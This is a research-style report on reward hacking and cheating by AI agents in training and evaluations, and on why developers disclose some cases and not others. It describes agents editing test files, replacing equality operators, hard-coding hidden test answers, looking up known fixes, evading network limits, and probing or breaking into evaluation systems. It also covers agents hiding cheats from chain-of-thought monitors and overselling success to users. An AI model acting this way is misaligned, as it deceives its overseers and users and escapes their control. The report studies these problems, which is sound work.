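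On CVE-Bench, by contrast, CAISI found that several models had exploited the same few tasks, which suggests that the loopholes were easy to find. Even GPT-4o, an older and weaker model, found one. It was supposed to send a specially crafted request that would trap the server in an endless loop, but it sent an endless stream of random data until the server stopped responding. A high cheating rate on this benchmark therefore partly reflects how easy a few tasks were to exploit.

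The table leaves out failed cheats, which were much more common than successful ones. All five models edited test files on SWE-bench, o4-mini most often, with eight instances. They changed expected outputs, suppressed errors or skipped failing tests. None of this worked, because the scoring system restores the original test files before it runs them. So this tampering, the behaviour closest to the deletion of failing tests that Anthropic reported from training, occurred in CAISI's evaluations but isn't counted in the published percentages. Flag guessing on Cybench isn't counted either, because it never succeeded. Every model tried it on at least one task, and some did so in most of their attempts.

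CAISI also looked for the exploit that developers report most often from training, in which an agent searches a project's history for the fix. Claude Opus 4 sometimes viewed later changes, but CAISI found no case in which it read the official fix for the bug it was working on.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published rates of attempted cheating instead. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, a monitor read transcripts of cybersecurity tasks with defined limits and rules. All five models AISI tested, from OpenAI and Anthropic, sometimes tried to cheat. The rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. This rate isn't directly comparable to CAISI's 0.3% on Cybench, because CAISI counted successful cheats. AISI also reviews transcripts by hand and knows of no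 successful cheat in the capability results it has published.

Common attempts included searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems that weren't the target, and probing the evaluation software to see whether it would leak the answer. In the most striking case, a configuration error had made the task impossible. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside service on the open internet to try to get into AISI's evaluation system, and set off a security alert.

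AISI also tested two easier ways of finding cheats, and neither worked well. The first was to ask models about their suspicious actions. The models didn't consistently admit to these actions, and described them as wrong less than half the time. The second was to read the models' chains of thought, which often contained no reasoning about the cheat. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides how much to write before each action, rarely wrote anything about the cheating action. By contrast, o3 had explained its tricks in code comments. AISI couldn't include GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5 in the chain-of-thought analysis because it didn't have full access to their reasoning.

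### Looking up fixes on public benchmarks

Agents tested on real bugs from public projects can often look up the known fix. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, June 2026) reports on an audit by Cursor, a company that sells an AI coding tool. Cursor had a model read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest effort setting, on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real bugs. The auditor model was given the problem and everything the agent did, but not whether the attempt passed. It judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, the agent had retrieved the fix instead of working it out.

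In 57% of all attempts, Opus 4.8 found the fix on the public web, usually in the project's own GitHub pages, and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9% it took the fix from the git history inside the environment. A few agents went further. One found a copy of the benchmark online that included the hidden tests, and another obtained hidden test files and hard-coded the exact error message those tests checked for. Only these last cases come close to test tampering, and CAISI calls the others solution contamination.

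Cursor then closed the main routes by deleting the git history before each attempt and blocking the network, except for approved package registries that agents need to install software. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6's score changed by less than one point.

If the audited Opus 4.8 attempts passed at the published rate of 87.1%, then about 55% of all attempts passed with a retrieved fix. Yet the score fell by only 14 points once Cursor closed the routes to those fixes, which suggests that Opus 4.8 could have fixed the bug without looking anything up in roughly three-quarters of these cases. The drop in the score therefore doesn't measure how often the model cheated.

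This calculation is rough, because Cursor may not have blocked every way of finding the fix. CAISI saw o3 install the newest version of a library from a package registry and read the fix there, and Cursor's rules still allow package installation. Jain also doesn't report how often the auditor model was wrong. Cursor's history rate is partly due to outdated environments, because Cursor used copies from before SWE-bench's maintainers removed later changes from them.

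Cursor has a commercial interest in the result because it competes with Anthropic's model, and Jain presents Cursor's private benchmark as less prone to the problem. But the audit made Cursor's own model look worst, so self-interest is a poor explanation for the result as a whole.

CAISI and Cursor both left the internet open on tasks drawn from public bug fixes. CAISI found two successful lookups of fixes in 2,490 attempts, while Cursor found hundreds in 731. Cursor's audit covered newer models, and the benchmarks and prompts also differed. Neither evaluator can say which difference mattered most, and they couldn't see whether training had rewarded these models for looking up fixes.

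### Whether stronger models cheat more

Researchers have also built public benchmarks that give models opportunities to cheat. ImpossibleBench changes the tests in existing coding benchmarks so that they contradict the written instructions. An agent that follows the instructions will fail these tests, so a pass means it cheated. EvilGenie gives agents programming problems in an environment where they can easily hard-code the answers or edit the test files, and checks for both. SpecBench measures reward hacking by agents on long coding tasks.

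Results from these benchmarks differ on whether more capable models cheat more. On ImpossibleBench they generally do, and CAISI's *Background* adds that some leading models cheated in a majority of cases. Rogero notes that Claude models were an exception, and that stronger models reward hacked less on SpecBench. Cursor found more reward hacking in newer models than in older ones, except among OpenAI's GPT models. AISI saw no clear trend and concluded that a developer's training methods matter as well as capability.

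Differences between the tasks may explain part of the disagreement. A stronger model is better at finding loopholes, but it can also do more of the work honestly, so it needs them less often. ImpossibleBench tasks can't be done honestly, so only the first effect remains. On ordinary tasks both effects are present, and the balance depends on how hard the tasks are for the models. Rogero describes two results that fit this explanation. On another benchmark, some models that don't cheat on standard tasks start cheating on harder versions. METR also found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of a task set called MirrorCode.

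A benchmark like ImpossibleBench measures how often a model exploits tests when it has no honest way to pass. That rate can't be converted into a rate for normal work, where the situation may be rare. Developers can also train for this situation, as Anthropic did in its experiment with tasks that reward a model only for accepting failure. An outsider who sees a low rate can't tell whether the model has stopped exploiting tests or has learned to recognise impossible tasks.

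### Cheating in ordinary coding sessions

Evaluations are still artificial, so Transluce tried to get closer to everyday use by examining transcripts of people's real coding sessions with AI agents, from the SWE-chat collection. In this August 2026 study, which Rogero summarises, Transluce looked for "overselling", where an agent lies about having succeeded, and "monitor evasion", where it weakens monitoring or review. Both were common, and nearly 2% of the transcripts contained behaviour that Transluce considered severe, meaning flagrant or highly consequential.

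Neither category corresponds to an exploit type from the training reports. A user session usually has no grader, so there is no scoring function to replace and no answer key to read. As in training, though, unfinished work appears finished, and here the user is the one fooled. This kind of study would probably never detect an agent's habit of replacing scoring functions, but it might record the same agent claiming that untested code works.

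Real sessions are also harder to judge. An evaluator running a benchmark can check a suspicious claim against the correct answer, but someone reading a user's transcript often has only the conversation to show whether the agent told the truth. Rare exploits are hard to study here too, because nobody can repeat a session many times under the same conditions to measure how often they occur.

### How the setup changes the rate

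Evaluators choose the instructions, the agent software and what the agent can see, and each of these can change how often a model cheats. METR tested the effect of instructions on o3. It took one RE-Bench task on which o3 often cheated, added a sentence or more to the prompt, and counted how often o3 described a plan to cheat in its first response. The percentages in Rogero's copy of the results correspond to these counts:

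| Added instruction | Runs with a plan to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 16 of 20 |
| Use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 19 of 20 |
| Do not cheat | 16 of 20 |
| Do not reward hack | 14 of 20 |
| Take no shortcuts, because researchers will use the code in work on Alzheimer's disease | 14 of 20 |

With 20 runs each, these differences could be chance, and METR concluded that the instructions had almost no effect. The counts may also be a little low, because METR reran prompts blocked by OpenAI's usage filter, which may have been more likely to block runs in which o3 was cheating.

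Other instructions seem to matter more. Jain reports that attempts to cheat increased when Cursor told the model to keep working without stopping. METR believes the wording of tasks and the surrounding agent prompts also affected the rates it observed for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it gives no figures.

In *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, CAISI reports finding that some of its rules had been missing or unclear. It had never told models that they couldn't look up walkthroughs on Cybench, or that they had to use the given vulnerability on CVE-Bench. It counted these shortcuts as cheating anyway, because its definition depends on what the evaluator meant to measure, not on whether the model broke a stated rule. CAISI has since added both rules. With the new prompts, its reviewer models also raised fewer false alarms. A lower cheating rate after such a change could therefore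 reflect better behaviour, more accurate reviewing, or both.

Evaluators also sometimes differ in whether they allow internet access. CAISI ran SWE-bench Verified with internet access and didn't learn that others had run it offline until it read their posted transcripts. It now runs coding evaluations fully offline, which prevents models from looking up answers on the web but also means CAISI can't see whether they would have done so successfully.

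The effort setting can matter as much as the choice of model. Cursor compared scores with and without its restrictions on SWE-bench Multilingual, a version of the benchmark that covers several programming languages. The gap for Opus 4.8 was between 3.8 and 5.2 points at the three lower settings, then rose to 8.2 and 9.1 at the two highest. An evaluator who tested only the middle setting would have measured less than half of the gap at the highest setting. Agent software probably has a similar effect, and for this or a similar reason METR limits its statement about Sol's record rate of cheating to runs with one particular program.

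The evidence on visible scoring code is weaker than the factor of 43 suggests, because RE-Bench and HCAST differ in several respects and METR didn't run the same tasks with the scoring code both shown and hidden. If METR's suggestion is right, a developer whose training environments hide their graders could see few such cheats from a model that produces many on RE-Bench.

### Rare cheats and lost history

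Outside evaluations are small compared with training runs, so they easily miss rare behaviour. Mythos Preview tried to evade its network limits in about 0.05% of training episodes. If a model did the same at that rate in an evaluation of 498 attempts, the number CAISI ran for each model on SWE-bench, a reviewer who caught every case would have about a 22% chance of seeing it even once (1 − 0.9995⁴⁹⁸). A 95% chance would take about 6,000 attempts. Developers can search hundreds of thousands of transcripts, as Anthropic does.

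More attempts wouldn't reveal cheats that disappeared before the evaluator got access to the model, such as Mythos Preview's notes to an imagined reviewer, which Anthropic removed during training. An early snapshot shows the model at one more point in training, but a habit could still have appeared and disappeared before that snapshot or between it and the later version.

The record of past graders is just as important. CAISI's transcripts, for example, contain the edited test files and the failed result but not the scores that any earlier edits received, so they would look the same in all three of these cases. The model may have learned to edit tests in training environments that didn't restore them, where doing so sometimes earned a reward. It may have trained only in environments that restored them, and picked up the habit from attempts that passed for other reasons. Or it may never have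 edited a test in training, and first tried it when CAISI gave it a hard bug.

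## Why some training observations are published and others are not

Suppose that late in a training run, a coding model discovers o3's trick of replacing the equality operator, and the grader gives it full reward. The public will learn of this only if the developer samples the transcript, flags it, recognises it as cheating, still thinks it worth reporting after fixing the grader, writes it up, and leaves it in the published version.

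### From a training episode to a published sentence

A developer can miss a rare cheat because it reviews only a sample of episodes. If a cheat appears in 100 of a run's 100 million episodes and the developer reviews 300,000 at random, the expected number of cases in the sample is 0.3, and there is a 74% chance that the sample contains none. If the cheat appears in 1,000 episodes, that chance falls to about 5%. Anthropic's reviews cover several hundred thousand transcripts, so they could miss a cheat that occurs once in a million episodes even if nobody made a mistake.

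Even if the transcript is in the sample, a monitor still has to flag it. A summarising model might reduce the episode to "wrote a fast program and passed the tests", which is accurate but leaves out the cheat. The monitored model's reasoning can also mislead the monitor, as it did in Anthropic's test on the PyPI incident.

Next, someone has to interpret the flag. The equality trick also exposes a bug in the grader, which should never have let a submission define its own comparison, so an engineer could reasonably record it as a bug. Anthropic's count of flawed environments mixes tampering with grader bugs, and its reviewers dismissed some correct warnings as false positives.

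Once the engineer fixes the comparison, later logs contain no successful uses of the trick, and the trick can seem irrelevant to a document about the finished model. Similarly, during training Anthropic removed Mythos Preview's habit of writing notes to an imagined reviewer, and disclosed the habit only months after publishing the system card.

Developers may also favour surprising behaviour when they write system cards. That would explain why Anthropic only briefly mentioned the deletion of failing tests, which was already familiar from earlier models. This is unfortunate for anyone studying overlap, because outside evaluators are also likely to see a cheat that several models share.

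Finally, an evaluator with internal access may describe the exploit, and the developer may redact the description. Readers know that Anthropic redacted important evidence from METR's assessment of AI research acceleration because METR was able to disclose the redaction. They get no such notice when a developer misses an exploit or leaves it out of its own card.

### The complaint about Mythos Preview

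Some readers thought Anthropic had played down a serious finding in the April card. Mythos Preview had sometimes tried to evade its network restrictions during training, and had succeeded in about 0.01% of episodes. One critic, extrapolating from public data, estimated that the run had included hundreds of millions of episodes. At 100 million episodes, the published rates would mean 50,000 attempts and 10,000 successes. The critic argued that readers would have grasped the problem much sooner if Anthropic had given counts like these instead of percentages.

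The complaint is partly right. Anthropic published the behaviour, with rates, and presented it as the most notable finding of its training review. But it didn't give the number of episodes or a breakdown by training stage, and it didn't make clear whether it had kept the changes to the model that resulted from the successful escapes.

The critic was also about 70% confident that training had rewarded the model tens of thousands of times for such escapes and so improved its hacking skills. This claim is harder to assess because, although a shortcut that worked presumably often earned a reward, Anthropic doesn't report how often. The low overall rate is also hard to reconcile with strong reinforcement, unless few tasks offered anything worth downloading.

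The critic first said the model had hacked Anthropic. Someone pointed out in reply that the model was not known to have run code on Anthropic's systems outside its sandbox, and the critic changed the wording.

Anthropic may have had a commercial reason to prefer percentages to counts. Anyone with both could work out how many episodes the training run contained, which competitors would like to know.

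### Reasons for withholding

Trade secrets are the best-documented reason that some training observations aren't published. A METR staff member wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that, when METR collected information for its Frontier Risk Report, evaluators had to justify in advance why each piece of information they wanted to publish was closely tied to the risk of misalignment. They couldn't ask a company to describe its training process in detail, so they had little chance of discovering a problem that nobody had thought to ask about.

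Secrecy explains why developers leave out numbers better than it explains why they leave out exploits, because a developer can apparently disclose a cheat without revealing much about how it trains its models. Qwen, for example, published the rule it used to block commands and gave rates for seven kinds of behaviour, but left out the number of attempts.

The evidence on legal exposure is more indirect. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed companies' answers to METR's questions, and the METR staff member describes the result as "a Very Official Response". The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Its drafters probably included this because companies were worried that reporting could be treated as one. None of this shows that a developer withheld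 a particular training exploit to avoid liability.

Developers might also withhold observations to protect their reputations, but embarrassment alone doesn't always prevent publication. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, and it was still published with the finding that Sol cheated more than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. Anthropic's August post, which described ignored warnings and accidental training on the chain of thought, was also unflattering. A company may still be keeping worse things to itself.

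Another worry is that publishing an exploit could teach it to later models, which may train on the description. The EU code allows companies to remove material from public summaries if it would undermine their safety measures, and this could include descriptions of exploits. Developers have still published common exploits in detail, including the exact command `git log --all`. Withholding that one would probably achieve little, because agents from several developers have already found it. There is a stronger case for withholding an unusual trick, such as replacing the equality operator, but METR published that too.

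Cheating can go unpublished because staff lack time, without anyone deciding to hide it. Haggstrom, in *The situation we are in*, quotes someone at METR as saying that evaluators and the companies' own safety and security teams feel "woefully under-resourced" for the pace of AI development. Anthropic discovered a case from January in August, a delay consistent with limited staff time. AI monitors reduce the work of reading logs, but people still have to check the flags, find the cause and write an account that colleagues will approve.

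### Reasons for publishing

Developers have a practical reason to look for cheats, because a model that copies fixes or fakes results is a worse product. Publishing lets them show that they solved the problem. Seven of the nine developer accounts compared earlier describe a remedy along with the exploit. The two exceptions are system card reviews, which Anthropic publishes regularly whether or not it has a solution. If this pattern holds generally, technical reports will overrepresent cheats that developers know how to stop.

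Disclosure can also earn credibility. In its post on Sol, METR credited OpenAI for monitoring internal use extensively, sharing the incidents it found and not training against the chain of thought. However, OpenAI earned this credit by telling METR, which a company can do without telling the public.

A developer might also publish because an outsider has already found the problem, or soon will. In the closest example, which happened outside training, OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that its agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Because the victim was another company, OpenAI could hardly count on keeping the incident private. This pressure is mostly absent when a model replaces a scoring function inside a training container, because nobody outside the company is affected.

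### The terms on which evaluators publish

Outside evaluators' reports go through a similar selection. METR evaluated Sol under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had a right of approval. According to a footnote in METR's post, the two informally understood that OpenAI would check for confidential information and intellectual property, not approve the conclusions about safety. METR did not change its conclusions, main points or tone as a result of the review.

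METR writes that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR could freely publish the parts that relied only on information that had since become public. It therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, though it supports this kind of trial and thinks it reasonable for developers to check for accidental leaks.

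A company's right to block publication has the most effect on findings from its training logs and internal incident reports, because nobody outside the company can reproduce them. These records are also the evidence that would show whether a cheat began in training. By contrast, once a model is public, anyone can run it on coding tasks and count the cheats.

Under the somewhat different terms of the Frontier Risk Report, companies could redact the information they had supplied, and for months only a small group at METR could see and discuss all of it. According to the staff member on Planned Obsolescence, new considerations and ways of framing the problem came up once METR could talk to more people. The report states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. In METR's judgement, then, the redactions didn't hide a contrary result, but this assurance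 can't cover information that METR never received.

The EU code gives evaluators firmer terms for models already on the market. Companies that sign it promise some independent evaluators free access and agree not to retaliate against them for publishing, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules. A company can't normally delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after learning of the findings. The access covers released models and their chains of thought, but not training logs. Embedded evaluators work under separate agreements.

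Employees who deal with evaluators are also limited in what they can share. According to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, OpenAI said on 9 October 2026 that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information. The three accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety, and Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. OpenAI replied that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

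### Legal reporting duties

The California and New York laws and the EU code do not expressly require developers to report test tampering that stays within training. Each could apply to an extreme case, but the report would go to a government body and might never be made public.

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

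- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or their modification or theft, resulting in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises
- loss of control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

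Only the last could plausibly cover a cheat that harmed nobody. It excludes behaviour in evaluations designed to elicit such deception, but not behaviour in training. However, a model that replaces an equality operator to pass a coding task is unlikely to meet the final condition, which concerns catastrophic risk. "Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

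Mythos Preview's behaviour is a harder case. The model subverted a control by getting around network restrictions, but Anthropic didn't describe it as deceiving anyone in doing so. The signs that it was considering how to disguise actions from its grader are closer to deception. Anthropic would still have had to conclude that the behaviour demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe, a judgement that developers initially make themselves.

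*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* notes that late amendments to the bill limited the categories for weight access and loss of control to cases causing death or injury. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, another change removed risk assessments of internally used models from the public disclosure requirements. Large developers now send confidential summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services instead.

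SB 53 also requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. Developers may redact trade secrets, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can and keep the original information for five years. These redaction safeguards don't apply to an exploit that the developer never included.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same four categories, so it has the same gap. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. From 2028, a state office must publish an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed.

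The EU code is optional, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may show compliance with the EU's AI Act in other ways. The code's deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the harm, such as a death, a serious cybersecurity breach or disruption to critical infrastructure. There is no separate deadline for a "near miss", in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Companies include data on near misses when they form a pattern that seems connected to a serious incident.

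Companies that follow the code must also give the EU's AI Office a Model Report before release, which is more likely than an incident report to cover tampering. It describes the model's training method and its propensities, which under the code include misalignment with human intent. It also includes at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, along with particular transcripts that are important for understanding a systemic risk. The code lists a chain of thought becoming less legible to humans as an example of information that may belong in the report, and Anthropic observed this while training Mythos 5. A pattern of tampering that affected the assessment of loss-of-control risk would seem to belong there too, but the code doesn't require a list of training exploits.

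| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Law | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Optional route to compliance |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining, or having good reason to believe, that an incident occurred | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | Office within the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
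| Public access to incident reports | Exempt from public records requests | Exempt; anonymised annual report from 2028 | No general duty to publish |
| Tampering confined to training | Only if deception shows materially higher catastrophic risk | Same as California | No specific duty; may belong in the Model Report |

SB 53 also protects employees who disclose certain dangers or violations of the law to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or a colleague with the authority to investigate. An employee who tells METR about an ordinary grader exploit would have trouble claiming this protection, because the list doesn't include outside evaluators and the exploit would probably not be the kind of danger the law describes.

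### Proposals for more disclosure

METR's *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?* (June 2025) describes what information METR thinks would give visibility into those risks (listed in METR's *Updates*, 2026). In July 2026, METR also proposed what should happen after a misalignment incident, covering which questions outside investigators should answer, what access they might need and how they should share their findings.

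An earlier proposal addresses the trade-secret problem by sending different information to different recipients. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, suggest that developers give details of training runs, including reward functions, only to governments. Information about safety incidents and near misses would go to governments, other developers and independent experts, but developers would receive it only if they contributed information themselves. A developer could then tell competitors that its model had learned to replace an equality operator without showing them the environment in which it happened. Kolt and colleagues concede that the two kinds of information overlap and are hard to separate.

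The METR staff member on Planned Obsolescence discusses a much more radical idea, "total research transparency", from the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes scenarios for advanced AI. It would let outsiders see nearly everything an AI company's researchers can see, so they could search for exploits themselves instead of relying on the developer's selection. The staff member likes the idea but expects a more limited system based on outside auditing, because full transparency would wipe out very valuable intellectual property and require the United States to give up much of its lead over China.

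Mandatory disclosure could discourage developers from looking for cheating. California's 15-day reporting period begins when a developer discovers an incident, so a company with poor monitoring would have less to report. Suppose two developers' models each cheat in 0.05% of episodes. A developer that checks 300,000 transcripts would expect to find 150 cases, while one that checks 3,000 would expect to find one or two. If each discovery brings paperwork and bad publicity, the first developer would face more of both because it checked more transcripts.

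One response is to require companies to look for cheating as well as report it. The EU code moves in this direction by committing companies to evaluate models at set points throughout development and to keep records before anything goes wrong. Samwald and colleagues argue that the relevant information may otherwise be lost, overwritten or scattered by the time a company notices a serious incident. Publishing the number of transcripts searched alongside the number of cheats found would also help readers tell whether a low count reflects a clean training run or a brief search.

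Another response is to make reporting less risky for developers. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI (2025)* draws on nine safety-critical industries and covers near-miss reports and voluntary channels as well as mandatory thresholds. Developers could be more willing to report if their reports were confidential and weren't treated as admissions of fault. But outsiders who want to compare training with evaluation may then never see the reports. New York's anonymised summaries are a compromise, but outsiders couldn't match a total with an evaluator's findings if it didn't identify the model or describe the exploit.

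Developers also have reasons to look for cheating even if they don't plan to publish what they find. Qwen's monitored model passed more benchmark attempts without suspected cheating than the unmonitored one, so finding and penalising cheating apparently produced a more useful model. This incentive is weaker for a company that cares mainly about headline scores, because the unmonitored model had a higher total pass rate.

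## How incomplete records distort the measured overlap

Developers and evaluators both publish incomplete lists of exploit types, so the measured overlap between training and evaluation can be far from the true overlap. The measured overlap will often be too small, but it can also be too large, depending on which exploit types are missing.

### Three measures of overlap

Let T be the set of exploit types that occur in a model's training, and E the set that occur when evaluators test it. The same letters will also stand for the number of types in each set, and S for the number in both. There are three simple ways to express the overlap:

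- **Jaccard index:** S / (T + E − S), the shared types divided by all the different types. It is 0 if the sets have nothing in common and 1 if they are identical.
- **Matched share of the evaluation list:** S / E, the fraction of evaluation exploits that also occurred in training.
- **Matched share of the training list:** S / T, the fraction of training exploits that also occurred in evaluation.

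An evaluator checking whether the cheats it found were already present in training needs S / E, while a developer checking how many training cheats turn up again in tests needs S / T. The Jaccard index combines the two ratios, which can be confusing when one set is much larger than the other. If training produced 40 exploit types and evaluation produced 20 of the same ones, every evaluation exploit would have a match in training, but the index would be only 0.5.

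All three measures depend on whether failed attempts count. Rogero describes how Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, a test of finding information online, and then tried to find and decode the answer key. Anthropic documented two successes and sixteen failures. Had those two attempts also failed, a list of successful cheats would have left this exploit out. Below, a type counts as occurring if the model attempts it at least once.

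### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that 40 exploit types occur in training, 20 occur in evaluation, and 15 occur in both. The true Jaccard index is 15/45, or 0.33. The matched share is 15/20, or 0.75, for the evaluation list and 15/40, or 0.375, for the training list.

Now suppose that the evaluator notices 60% of the types that occur in its tests and publishes all of those, and that the developer notices and publishes 25% of the types that occur in training. The detection rate is then 0.6 and the disclosure rate 0.25. If neither rate depends on the type of exploit, the expected results are:

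1. The developer publishes 40 × 0.25 = 10 types.
2. The evaluator publishes 20 × 0.6 = 12 types.
3. A shared type appears in both lists only if the developer discloses it and the evaluator detects it. The chance of this is 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15, so 15 × 0.15 = 2.25 types match on average.
4. The apparent Jaccard index is 2.25 / (10 + 12 − 2.25), or about 0.11.

The matched share of the evaluation list falls from 0.75 to 2.25/12, or about 0.19. Someone comparing the two lists would conclude that fewer than one in five evaluation cheats had also occurred in training, when three in four had.

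With uniform rates, each matched share equals its true value multiplied by the other side's rate. For the evaluation list, that is 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.19, so only more disclosure by the developer would raise it. If the evaluator noticed all 20 types, the expected number of matches would rise to 3.75, but the share would still be 3.75/20, or about 0.19.

Ecologists have the same problem when they compare the species in two places. Larremore (2019), in *Bayes-optimal estimation of overlap between populations of fixed size*, gives an example of two populations with ten species each, five of them shared. The true Jaccard index is 0.33, but if a researcher samples nine of the ten species from each population, the index calculated from the samples averages 0.29, and the error grows as the samples get smaller.

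Chance also affects the measured overlap. In another of Larremore's examples, two populations of 16 have five members in common, and a researcher samples eight from each. One pair of samples shares four members, and another shares none. In the worked example above, if each type is included or omitted at random, independently of the others, the published lists have about a 9% chance of having no matches and about a 6% chance of having five or more.

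Outsiders can't correct the matched share because they don't know the disclosure rate. Dividing 0.19 by a disclosure rate of 0.25 gives back the true share of roughly 0.75, but 0.19 would also fit a true share of 0.375 with a disclosure rate of 0.5, or a true share of 1 with a disclosure rate of 0.19. Larremore's correction requires the total size of each population, so it works for the malaria genes in the paper because each parasite has about 60 of them. Nobody knows how many exploit types a training run contained, and developers don't publish a random sample of them.

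### Selective disclosure

Developers may be more likely to disclose some types of training exploits than others. The next table keeps the illustrative sets and the detection rate of 0.6 but changes which training exploits the developer discloses.

| Disclosure (illustrative) | Types disclosed | Jaccard index | Matched share of evaluation list | Matched share of training list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
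| Complete records on both sides | 40 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| 25% of all types | 10 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.225 |
| 60% of shared types, 5% of the rest | 10.25 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| 5% of shared types, 40% of the rest | 10.75 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

If the developer discloses 60% of the 15 shared types and 5% of the other 25, it publishes an average of 10.25 types, nine of them shared. The evaluator detects 60% of those nine, so 5.4 types match. The matched share of the training list is 5.4/10.25, or about 0.53, which is above the true 0.375. If the developer instead discloses 5% of the shared types and 40% of the others, only 0.45 types match on average, and the matched share falls to about 0.04.

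Selective disclosure can therefore make the estimate too high or too low. Readers can't detect the error from the length of the list, since the developer discloses about ten types in all three cases. The row with 60% has a Jaccard index of 0.32, which is almost exactly right, but only because the lists overstate the training share and understate the evaluation share, and the two errors cancel out.

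Developers' accounts contain signs of both patterns. Most describe a remedy along with the exploit, and evaluators are less likely to see a cheat that the developer has trained away, which would lower the apparent overlap. But the exploit developers report most often is searching a project's history, which outsiders know well and have also found. This would raise the apparent overlap.

As long as the evaluator is equally likely to notice every type, incomplete disclosure can't raise the matched share of the evaluation list above its true value. The matched share can exceed that value if evaluators notice shared types more easily, for instance because they search for cheats developers have already described. Suppose the developer discloses 90% of the shared types, and the evaluator notices 80% of the shared types but only 20% of the others. The evaluator's list then has 13 types, 10.8 of which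 match, for a share of 0.83 instead of the true 0.75.

### Rare cheats and large training runs

Even if both sides published everything they saw, a training run would probably yield a longer list of cheats than an evaluation because it contains far more attempts. A cheat that occurs in a fraction *p* of attempts has a 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of appearing at least once in *n* independent attempts. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview tried to evade network limits at a rate of 0.05%. At that rate, the chance is 39% in 1,000 attempts and practically 100% in a million.

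This affects the overlap even if a model behaves identically in both settings. As an illustration, take 40 exploit types in four groups of ten. Each type in the most common group occurs in one run in 100, and the types in the other groups occur in one in 1,000, one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. A million training episodes would almost certainly include all 40. In an evaluation of 1,000 runs, the expected number of types from each group is:

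- 10.0 that occur in one run in 100
- 6.3 that occur in one in 1,000
- 1.0 that occur in one in 10,000
- 0.1 that occur in one in 100,000

The total is about 17.4, which makes the Jaccard index 17.4/40, or 0.43. The whole gap between 0.43 and 1 comes from the number of runs, though an outsider might conclude that the model cheats differently when someone tests it. The number of runs doesn't distort the matched share of the evaluation list, because every type that occurred in evaluation also occurred in training.

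That share becomes less informative in very large training runs, though. Over hundreds of millions of episodes, a model might try almost any cheat it is capable of at least once, so nearly every evaluation exploit would have a match in the logs. A single case in training would hardly explain a cheat that appears in 5% of evaluation runs. Comparing only the types of cheat that exceed a minimum rate in both settings would be more meaningful, but evaluators would need enough runs to estimate that rate. In 1,000 runs, they would expect to see a one-in-1,000 cheat just once.

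Even a large search will also miss incidents in transcripts it leaves out. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts for cases where models had reached the internet, and found three incidents. It had used an AI agent to pick out the evaluations in which internet access was possible, but the agent overlooked a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, so reading the 141,000 more carefully would not have revealed it. Anthropic noticed the omission while assembling transcripts for METR. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found no further incidents of similar severity.

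### Broad and narrow categories

The overlap also depends on how finely an analyst divides cheats into types. For example, developers have reported models deleting failing tests, finding the fix in a project's history, and getting past network limits to download useful data during training. Outside evaluators have reported models making tests skip, finding the fix in a project's history, and replacing the equality operator. The table classifies these six reports in three ways.

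| Categories | In both lists | In one list only | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact method | Project history | Deleting tests, evading network limits, skipping tests, replacing the operator | 1/5 = 0.2 |
| What the model used or changed | Project history, test files | Internet, scoring code | 2/4 = 0.5 |
| CAISI's two categories | Solution contamination, grader gaming | None | 2/2 = 1 |

An analyst who chose the categories after seeing both lists could report almost any overlap. If the categories were narrow enough, nothing would match, because no two models write exactly the same code.

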